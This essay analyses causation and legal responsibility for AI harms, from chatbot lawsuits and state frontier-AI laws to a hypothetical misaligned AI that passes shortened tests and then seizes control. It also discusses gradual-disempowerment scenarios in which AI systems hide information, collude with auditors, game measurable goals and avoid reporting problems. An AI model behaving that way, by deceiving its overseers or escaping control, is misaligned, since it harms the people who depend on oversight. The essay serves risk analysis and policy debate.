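Courts are already hearing arguments over whether tracing the cause of a harm should stop at the user's own act. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help write a suicide note. Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* says the case is apparently the first to test whether a chatbot can count as a consumer product that caused an injury.

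OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said it was "not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also argued that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event" (Booth, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*, 2025), his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*).

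The family's lawyer called OpenAI's response disturbing. The lawyer said it did not address their claims, including that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI pushes back in teen suicide lawsuit*. The complaint attributes the death to "deliberate design choices", according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*.

The two sides are partly making different comparisons. By citing earlier risk factors, OpenAI compares Adam with the many users who come to no harm, which makes his history stand out. The family compares the model OpenAI released with a safer one it could have released, which makes the design stand out. Both could be right, since they are answering different questions. Product liability law mostly deals with the family's question, though the family would still have to show that a safer design would probably have saved Adam.

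The argument from Adam's history may also work against OpenAI. If he was already vulnerable, his act was less free, and if he told the chatbot so, the danger was easier to foresee. The chatbot directed him to help in more than 100 messages, which suggests that the system detected the danger. Under an old legal rule, defendants must also take their victims as they find them, so a victim's earlier vulnerability does not usually excuse the person who harms them.

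Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, but they have made an exception for people with a duty to prevent it. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a man died by suicide in a police cell. The police knew he was at risk, although a doctor had found no sign of mental illness. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the chain of causation, because it was the act the police had a duty to guard against. But they halved the damages because he shared responsibility for his death. A jury could similarly divide responsibility in the Raine case, and the words "in whole or in part" leave room for that.

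An attack on other people differs from Adam's case. A murderer is highly culpable, as the doctrine requires, but few people would say that of a 16-year-old in despair. Adam was OpenAI's customer, and companies owe duties to their customers that they may not owe to strangers. The victims of a pandemic would never have used the chatbot, so the company may not owe them those duties, but nobody could say that they had misused it or chosen any part of what happened to them.

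A lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raises the question of harm to strangers. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The widow has replied that constitutional free speech protection does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

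No court seems to have ruled on OpenAI's causal argument in the Raine case by October 2026, and the number of suits has grown. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week that month. California's case over the Hugging Face break-in also depends on foreseeability, but no person chose the harm in that case.

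### Laws about contribution

Legislators can settle part of the question before anybody is hurt. In 1978, California overturned *Vesely v. Sager* by amending its civil code to declare that drinking alcohol, rather than serving it, is the proximate cause of the injuries a drunk person inflicts on others. This mostly protected bars from suits over those injuries.

Recent AI laws take a different approach:

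| Law | Causal wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | harm "caused or materially enabled by" a model | Vetoed in 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version | the same | Replaced in 2026 |
| California SB 53 | risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to harm | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | the same | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | the same | In force from January 2027 |

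The last three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define in virtually identical terms, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things.

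One of these, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is giving "expert-level assistance" with the creation or release of a biological weapon. Another is committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The oversight condition applies only to the attacks and crimes. A person is expected to ask for help with a weapon, so that person's free choice does not take the risk outside the definition, just as the theft in *Kush* did not excuse the school.

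The California law (in CounselStack's copy) and the Illinois law do not count information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion works much like Lipton's test of likelihood, since help that the attacker could easily have found elsewhere did little to make the attack more likely.

The 2025 version of New York's law dealt with attackers more explicitly. As *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains, it covered harms that a model had caused or materially enabled, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Harm that an intervening human actor inflicted would count as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's act was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

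The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website replaced the entire article that contained this clause. The new definition follows California's, which does not mention intervening actors. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the remaining exclusions: public information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer can therefore no longer argue that an attack falls outside the Act because one of the three conditions was not met, although the risk must still be foreseeable.

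These definitions determine which risks a company has to assess, manage and report, but they do not make the developer liable for the pandemic. The New York Act gives victims no right to sue under it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois text also rules this out, but preserves any rights people have under other laws. Victims would have to bring an ordinary negligence or product liability claim. The developer could still argue that the attacker's crime was an intervening act, but the victims could point to the company's own published assessment of the risk.

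The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That wording fits an agent that attacks a company on its own better than a chatbot that answers a murderer's questions. If the developer had trained the chatbot to refuse, its answer would be unintended, but a court might still decide that the attacker, not the chatbot, acted against the victims.

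### How a threshold differs from a choice

The earlier phrase, "caused or materially enabled", keeps the everyday distinction between causing a harm and merely making it possible, but gives both the same legal consequence. "Materially contribute" drops the distinction. Under either phrase, the developer's role only has to be large enough to matter, so nobody has to decide whether the attacker or the developer was "the cause".

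The Illinois text doesn't define how large that is. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a British case about lung disease, a worker had breathed dust from two sources. His employer was at fault for only one, which probably produced less of the dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable and treated any contribution that was more than trivial as material. An American court might set a higher threshold for an AI developer.

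Several parties can meet a threshold like this at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack like the one described has a 10% chance of becoming a pandemic. Without the chatbot's help the chance would be 1%, and with strong public-health defences it would also be 1%. Without the attacker it would be zero. The attacker then accounts for all of the risk, and the chatbot's help and the weak defences each account for nine-tenths of it. Each figure measures how much difference one factor made, so one doesn't have to fall when another rises, and together they add up to 280%. The Florida jury's percentages for Tesla and its driver, by contrast, were shares of the liability.

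Courts can hold several people liable for one harm without ranking them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when each of several wrongdoers was necessary to an injury, each is commonly liable for the whole of it. Many American states have limited this rule. Where it still applies, a victim could recover full compensation from the developer alone, provided the attacker's crime does not excuse the developer. That would matter after a pandemic because the attacker would not be able to pay.

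## If a misaligned AI takes over after a race to build it

In the pandemic case somebody intended the harm, but an AI could also bring about a catastrophe that nobody intended. Suppose two companies are competing to build the most capable AI system. One of them has planned six months of safety tests. Its managers hear that the rival is about to release a system, so they stop testing after six weeks and release their own. The system has picked up an aim nobody gave it, to gain control of as much computing power as possible, but it behaved well throughout the tests. After its release it copies itself onto computers around the world and takes over the networks that people would need to shut it down.

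The takeover depended on the system's aim, because a system without that aim would not have taken over, however little the company had tested it. It also depended on the race if the full six months of tests would have exposed the aim, because without a rival the company would have finished the tests and held the system back. Both factors then pass the but-for test, so people who blame the system's aim and people who blame the race could agree on everything that happened.

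### Accident, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described the then prevailing approach of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accidents were harms from AI systems that behaved in unintended ways, so on this division the takeover is an accident.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that the misuse and accident perspectives both "tend to focus only on the last step in a causal chain", meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They wanted to add a structural perspective, which is where the idea of structural risk comes from.

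They distinguished the perspectives by what each would lead us to change. Someone thinking about misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or access, and someone thinking about accidents wants a more careful or competent engineer. Both assume that changing one agent could make the harm much less likely. From the structural perspective, the risk would often stay about the same whatever any one agent did. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

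This is a but-for test applied to one agent at a time, and its result for the takeover depends on the rest of the industry. If only this company was close to building such a system, a more cautious manager could have prevented the disaster. If five companies were about to release similar systems with as little testing, stopping this release would only have delayed a takeover. The system's aims would then fail the test, like the gang members whose chief had others ready to commit the crime. The race would still pass, because without it all five companies would have finished testing.

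Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was the Uber crash. They wrote that engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Nine months later, the NTSB's report attributed the decision to a conflict between Volvo's radar and Uber's. The engineers did worry about false alarms, and they may have felt the pressure too, but the example is weaker evidence of a structural cause than it seemed in early 2019.

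A later forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argues against treating structure as a third category beside the other two. It instead treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so the takeover can be an accident that also has structural causes. On this view, asking what share of AI risk is structural makes no sense, but we can ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed.

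### Whether "accident" excuses the company

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger thinks the word "accident" does harm. In his short post *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he predicts that companies will deploy AI recklessly unless somebody regulates them, because most people will accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit. If a disaster follows, calling it an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that a supervillain planned it. Krueger selects the cause by fault, so he would single out the people who ignored an obvious danger.

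Several readers of Krueger's post understood the word "accident" differently. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented that it seems to invite blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" sounds much more as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter pointed out that President Carter's commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame.

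These replies seem right about ordinary English, but Krueger later clarified that he mainly objects to offering the two words as the only choices, because negligence then has no place of its own. A commenter on the *Clarifications* post suggested borrowing a finer scale from the law:

- **Intent:** the person wanted the harm.
- **Oblique intent:** the person knew the harm would follow as a side effect.
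- **Recklessness:** the person knew it might follow.
- **Negligence:** the person should have known that it might.
- **Accident:** nobody could have expected the person to know.

The managers who cut six months of tests to six weeks were at least negligent, and they were reckless if their own staff had warned them. But the scale applies only to people's conduct, so it leaves out the system's aims, and the race counts as at most an excuse.

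### Critch and Russell's decision tree

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wanted a scheme in which every large-scale harm from AI would have a place. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort harms by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the risk, whether those people formed one group, and whether they acted deliberately. They arrange this as a series of questions:

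1. Did a unified group create the AI? If not, the type is "diffusion of responsibility".
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is "willful indifference".
5. Did they act for a state? The answer separates state weaponization from criminal weaponization.

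One company built the system in our example and surely expected it to matter, so the type of catastrophe depends on the answer to the third question. The takeover counts as "worse than expected" if the managers believed that six weeks of testing was enough, and as "willful indifference" if they knew the system might be dangerous.

No question in the tree is about what the system was aiming at or why the company hurried. Critch and Russell do discuss unintended aims, for example in a story about an email assistant that gets more approval when it makes users nervous and gradually teaches them to distrust each other. They classify that story as "worse than expected" because the assistant's creators meant well.

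The tree also counts harm as willful indifference even if the company responsible took every precaution, because a company that expects a substantial risk still answers yes to the third question and no to the fourth. That would now cover much of the industry, since executives at several leading companies have publicly said that AI could escape human control. Critch and Russell note that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, and they do not claim that covering every case makes a scheme useful.

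Other writers put the race or the system's aims in a separate category. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list four sources of risk that each warrant intervention: malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, ask who or what bears "primary responsibility". They count misalignment as a cause but call race dynamics a "risk amplifier" that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe.

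In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy each needs. They count a harm as structural only if nobody could have prevented it simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

| Scheme | What decides the heading | Where the takeover goes |
|---|---|---|
| Accident or misuse | Whether the last person or system in the chain was being used for harm | Accident |
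| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Whether changing one agent would reduce the risk | Accident, with structural causes if rivals were ready to do the same |
| Critch and Russell | What the creators expected and intended | Worse than expected, or willful indifference |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Whether the source warrants intervention | AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs |
| Grey and Segerie | Who or what is primarily responsible | Misalignment, amplified by the race |
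| Shah and colleagues | Which kind of remedy the risk needs | Misalignment |

Most of these writers accept that real cases will overlap. Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which did not fit neatly into one category. The choice of category still affects which risks a plan covers. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan, partly because an AI developer finds them much harder to address. That is reasonable in a plan for one company, and Collingwood would have predicted it, since he held that people call the condition they can control the cause.

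### Which takeover question people are asking

On Hesslow's account, which condition we call the cause depends on the comparison we make. If we ask why this system seized control when another system, released just as hastily, did not, the answer is this system's aims. Both companies were racing, so the race can't explain the difference. If we ask why the company released a system it had not finished testing, the answer is the race.

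The two answers are compatible because one explains the takeover and the other explains the release. Using the race to explain the takeover itself requires a different comparison, with a world in which a slower industry built the same system and the tests revealed its aim.

If the rival was under the same pressure and finished its tests anyway, the race can't explain why only one company cut its tests, so the managers' decision is the better explanation. The company might still prefer to talk about the race, because that makes the release look like something any company would have done.

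We can't separate the two factors by comparing cases if the race also produced the aims. Suppose the company was too rushed to check its training tasks, and some of them rewarded the system for grabbing computing power. The race led to careless training, the training led to the aim, and the aim led to the takeover. A slower company would have had neither the race nor the aim, so the two are links in one causal chain, like the driver's alarm clock and his speed.

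### What the strength formula predicts

Icard and colleagues' formula for causal strength gives a rough prediction of what people would say. Suppose harmful aims have a probability of 0.2 and a race has a probability of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but they fit the idea that companies usually race and AI systems usually behave well.

| | Harmful aims, P = 0.2 | Race, P = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
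| Either enough | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

In the story, the takeover required both the race and the system's harmful aims, so the formula predicts that people will name the aims. In the world described by the bottom row, harmful aims lead to a takeover even after full testing. A race also ends in a loss of control there even if every system has the aims its developers intended, perhaps because companies hand over more and more decisions to keep up. The formula predicts that people who believe they live in that world will name the race.

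The prediction also depends on how normal racing seems, because a factor's P can fall when people think the factor is wrong. If the public came to think racing was wrong, its P might fall from 0.8 to 0.3. If both factors are needed, the strengths would then be 0.86 for the aims and 0.76 for the race, so the gap would shrink from 0.6 to 0.1. Campaigners who say that no responsible company would race may therefore change which cause people name, even if they add no new facts about AI.

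The formula's scores don't measure how much preventing each factor would reduce the risk. If a takeover requires both factors and they are independent, its probability is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Halving the probability of either harmful aims or a race lowers it to 8%. Equal proportional reductions in either factor therefore lower the risk equally, even though the formula gives the aims nearly three times the strength of the race. It makes sense to target whichever factor people can reduce more easily and reliably.

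People might also name neither and single out the company, much as Carro and Lagnado's participants did with the careless developer.

### The case for blaming the system's aims

A successful takeover might leave nobody able to hold an inquiry, so people are arguing about its cause now, and their argument is about how to prevent it.

Alignment researchers, who study how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, can argue that solving this problem would make the race survivable. Airlines compete hard, but their competition seldom kills passengers because engineers know how to build safe aircraft. Similarly, if developers could reliably produce systems with the intended aims, a company that rushed its release would ship a product with more faults, but not one that seizes control. Without that knowledge, slowing the race would only delay the release of a dangerous system.

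The plan by Shah and colleagues comes close to putting this into practice. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that AI may speed up its own development, so they look for safeguards that companies can add quickly to existing methods. They want to train systems to have the right aims. In case that training fails, they also want to monitor each system and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted insider. They assume that small increases in computing power and effort will not cause sudden jumps in ability, but they do not assume any limit on the speed of progress in calendar time.

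One weak point in this case is that a method has to be quick enough for a company in a hurry to use it. The managers in our story could have found the AI's aim by finishing the tests, but they left them unfinished to save time. Shah and colleagues themselves say that technical solutions are only part of the solution, and that companies need shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety.

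The system's aims are also not the only danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that several independent catastrophic risks would remain even if developers aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. For example, a group that controlled such a system might use it to dominate the world. This weakens the claim that better aims would make racing safe, but not the claim that they would have prevented the takeover in our story.

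### The case for blaming the race

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories see a real risk that AI's abilities will outpace people's capacity to understand or control it, and say that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for the slowdown itself.

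Advocates of slowing down argue that alignment is unsolved partly because the race leaves too little time to solve it. They can add that a slower race would make every release safer, while fixing one system's aims does nothing for the next hurried release. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed, worries that work on reducing the risks may not keep up with new models that arrive every couple of weeks. His colleague Leo Gao concluded that, since nobody is willing to stop alone, "to survive we must coordinate to slow down".

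In September, five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California said they feared a catastrophe resulting from AI companies' "rush to build highly capable AI systems before solving problems of alignment and safety" (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They present the rush as the cause and the unsolved problems as the circumstance that makes it dangerous. They asked the companies to negotiate a framework for pacing that outsiders could verify.

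Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved towards this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he recalls that proposals to slow down made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

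In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Competition most directly weakens the last of these, but he blames neither the race nor the model's aims alone. He still rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

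Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei more or less has to hold this view. Anthropic aims to lead the field so that other companies will copy its safety practices, which makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If careful work can't do that, Anthropic is adding to the race.

Slowing down might not have prevented the takeover in our story. Some researchers who signed the July statement doubt that more testing would be enough. One of them, from Google DeepMind, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". If so, the system might have passed the full six months of tests, in which case the managers' decision to cut them short would fail the but-for test. The race could still pass it, but only if a slower industry would have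 used the time to invent better tests or training. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the statement plays down the danger, is also sceptical that security measures could contain an AI that kept improving itself.

The word "slower" also covers very different proposals:

- **Fourteen days.** Anthropic will wait that long before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and says the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).
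- **Sixty to ninety days.** Amodei wants legislation to impose a waiting period of about this length on all frontier companies, with power for an agency to extend it.
- **Many years.** Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take this long to make the risk very small. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China.
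- **No fixed limit.** The Future of Life Institute's 2025 open letter, which more than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Unless the agency extended the period, the delay would be far shorter than the year or two that Amodei said could make a great difference. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he writes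 that he had thought Amodei was proposing 50 km/h, but that 85 would have been more accurate, and that the driver needs to stop.

Whether the race caused the takeover in our story is also a question of degree. With two more weeks of tests, the company would probably still have failed to detect the system's aim, and the system would have taken over anyway. With ten more years, researchers might have learned how to build a system without such an aim. Amodei and Lifland could both say that the race was a cause, but they disagree about how much slower the industry would have had to go to prevent the takeover, which depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

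## If human control is lost gradually and nobody in particular is at fault

In the takeover story, the AI system had a harmful aim and its makers had cut its tests short. People could also lose control without a harmful aim or shortened tests. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system plan its rotas because it does this better than the managers did. A bank lets one approve loans, and a ministry lets one draft regulations. Each step is lawful and saves money, and for some years people can reverse any of them. Then the staff who knew the work retire, the systems come to deal mostly with one another, and no government can switch them off without cutting off food and power.

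Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. As *Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarises their argument, AI will outcompete people for roles in the economy and culture, and as those systems come to need people less, people will become less able to keep them in line with human values. The paper adds that people may first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams work faster but their output reflects human values less well, people could start to lose control while they still hold the jobs.

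*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, applies the argument to governments, which would have less reason to look after citizens whose work no longer funded the state. It compares such governments with those that live on oil revenue. The paper exaggerates how poor people in Saudi Arabia and Oman are, but the comparison is mainly about citizens' bargaining power.

Elections and shareholder meetings might continue while people gradually lose control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that formal authority can outlast real influence, and calls the loss permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence. The forecast of gradual loss depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

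### Three stories of gradual loss

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI will help organisations most with goals they can measure. A police force can measure reported crime more easily than crime itself, so a powerful system might lower reported crime by hiding information and suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually choosing them would become too complex for people, and AI would do that too. Christiano thinks there may be no single point when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong.

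In a later story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines a society that handles the early problems well. An AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. Engineers respond with more audits, more cameras, and penalties for fraud discovered later. Eventually nobody understands the checking machinery, and it breaks down without reporting any trouble. At one stage people could still have shut everything down, but any country that did so alone would have become militarily irrelevant.

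Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts more weight on competition. In this scenario, companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another and form a "production web" that needs no human input. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

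### Why the usual rules pick out nobody

Suppose ten firms run a country's power, food and transport, and one after another they all hand everything over to AI. People can take back control as long as at least four of the firms keep staff who can do the work without AI, so people lose control when the seventh firm hands everything over.

No firm passes the but-for test. If any one had refused, the other nine would still have handed over control, and seven were enough. Mackie's analysis doesn't make any firm a cause either, because it requires that no sufficient set of conditions without that firm was complete. For any given firm, 36 of the 120 possible sets of seven handovers leave it out, and all 36 were complete because all ten firms handed over control.

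The other rules don't help much:

- **Abnormality.** Each firm did what firms normally do and broke no law. The formula for causal strength from Icard and colleagues gives all ten the same score.
- **Deliberate acts.** Every board chose freely, but none of them intended the country to lose control.
- **Contrast.** Comparing the firms with one another explains nothing, because they all did the same thing.
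- **Nearness.** The seventh firm completed the set, so it resembles the chairman whose casting vote decides a measure. But if it had refused, the eighth firm would have completed the set instead, and nobody at the time may have known that seven was the limit.

Researchers who classify AI risks face the same difficulty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, and lists the entity behind it as "variable".

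### Varying the participants

If no participant stands out as the cause, we can test whether it matters who the participants were. We imagine different firms, managers or AI systems in the same circumstances, and then the same participants in different circumstances. If control would still be lost in the first case but not in the second, the process they were part of is a better candidate for the cause than any one participant.

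Critch calls such a process a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means that it continues when disturbed, and "agent-agnostic" means that it matters little who does which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and anybody can walk in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one member. In the production web, competition pushes companies back into the process, since a company that holds out loses business to companies that don't.

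As an invented example, suppose each of the ten firms decides independently and has a 90% chance of handing over under strong competition, whoever runs it, and a 30% chance under weak competition.

| What we change | Chance that people lose control |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Replace the managers of all ten firms | 98.7% |
| Make one firm certain to refuse | 94.7% |
| Weaken the competition | 1.1% |

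We assumed that the 90% holds whoever is in charge, so our example can't show that it does. In a real case somebody would have to show that, perhaps by comparing firms with very different managers. Critch's stories have the same limitation. Critch tells the production web story several ways, with engineers losing their jobs before managers, or with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, and it always ends badly. But Critch chose those endings, so the stories illustrate how the outcome could survive such changes without being evidence that it would.

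Woodward's related notion of robust sufficiency is the extent to which a cause produces the same effect across a range of other conditions. Malnutrition was robustly sufficient in the case of Woodward's patient, because it mattered little which infection she caught. Competition is like the malnutrition, and each firm's decision is like an infection.

Robust sufficiency doesn't depend on how common a cause is, so competition could still qualify. People who look for an abnormal cause would treat competition as background because it is so normal, like the oxygen in a fire.

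Robustness alone can't settle the choice, though. Oxygen would also be present whoever the managers were, and without it there would be no firms. We exclude it because it was equally present in the countries and periods where people kept control. A similar objection applies to competition, because firms competed for centuries without anybody losing control of them. Competition leads to loss of control only if AI systems can do the work, and perhaps only if those systems have the wrong aims.

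### Whether this is still misalignment

Christiano and Critch argued over that last condition in the discussion of Critch's post. Christiano thinks the production web is a story about misaligned AI, because the companies end up destroying their own shareholders along with everybody else. An AI chief executive that wanted what its shareholders wanted would tell them what was happening and help them look for a way out. If the systems know of actions that would be far better for their owners and don't take them, he argues, they are badly misaligned.

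Christiano also doubts that competition would force an aligned company to sacrifice people, because keeping them safe costs little compared with what an advanced economy produces. He estimated that if one group reinvested 95% of its income while the average was 99%, its share of the world would fall by only about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can weaken it with the owners' consent. An AI chief executive might at first check its decisions with the board. This slows the company, so the board tells the AI to check less often. The AI may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't reach an agreement, and Critch attributes the failure to that. An advantage too small to alarm regulators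 could also decide which companies or countries dominate if it lasts for years.

Christiano answered that a central example of misalignment is a system that keeps its board content while drifting further from what the board really wants. Another participant argued that trustworthy AI advisers would warn governments about the danger, and that a few great powers could then force everyone to slow down.

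Christiano and Critch disagree partly about a word, since both think the AI in the story has drifted from what people want. Their substantive disagreement is about whether people would lose control if AI systems served their owners faithfully and competition was just as fierce. Christiano thinks good alignment would be enough to prevent the production web. Critch thinks better alignment would make companies less tempted to give up checks on their AI systems but might not stop them. The answer probably depends on how long the checks take. If an afternoon with the board is enough to keep an AI on course, few companies would need to give that up, but if every check takes months, competition would put heavy pressure on them to do so.

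Christiano seems right about the production web as Critch first told it, because it is hard to see why systems that served their shareholders would use up the air those shareholders breathe. The version with the board is more convincing. Its owners lose control by accepting slightly less of it every year, even if no AI works against them. Christiano's 2021 story challenges the opposite view, that cooperation would be enough. Countries in it have treaties, regulators and plenty of audits, but people still lose control because the systems act only to avoid reports of problems. Competition between the United States and China also contributes, however, so the story doesn't isolate misalignment as the cause.

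Their research priorities differ in the same way. Christiano thinks work on aligning individual systems is the easiest way to make progress. Critch would rather see additional researchers work on how companies and countries can bargain with each other, because companies already have commercial reasons to align their own products. Christiano also pointed out that people could have averted the catastrophe in the 2021 story in many ways, including better alignment, international deals or more far-sighted institutions, and that a reader could highlight any of these as a causal factor.

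### Triggering and structuring causes

A slow decline may also end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a triggering event causes a collapse. Greenhouse gases build up similarly, from emissions that each seem minor.

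Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined scenario set in 2040. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hacked household devices can attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with.

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits this route well. A triggering cause makes something happen at a particular moment, and a structuring cause sets things up so that the trigger has that effect. In one of his examples, a terrorist plants a bomb in a general's car, and days later the general turns the ignition key and dies. Turning the key triggered the explosion, but only because the terrorist had wired the bomb to the ignition. Almost everybody would say that the terrorist killed the general,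 even though the general acted last.

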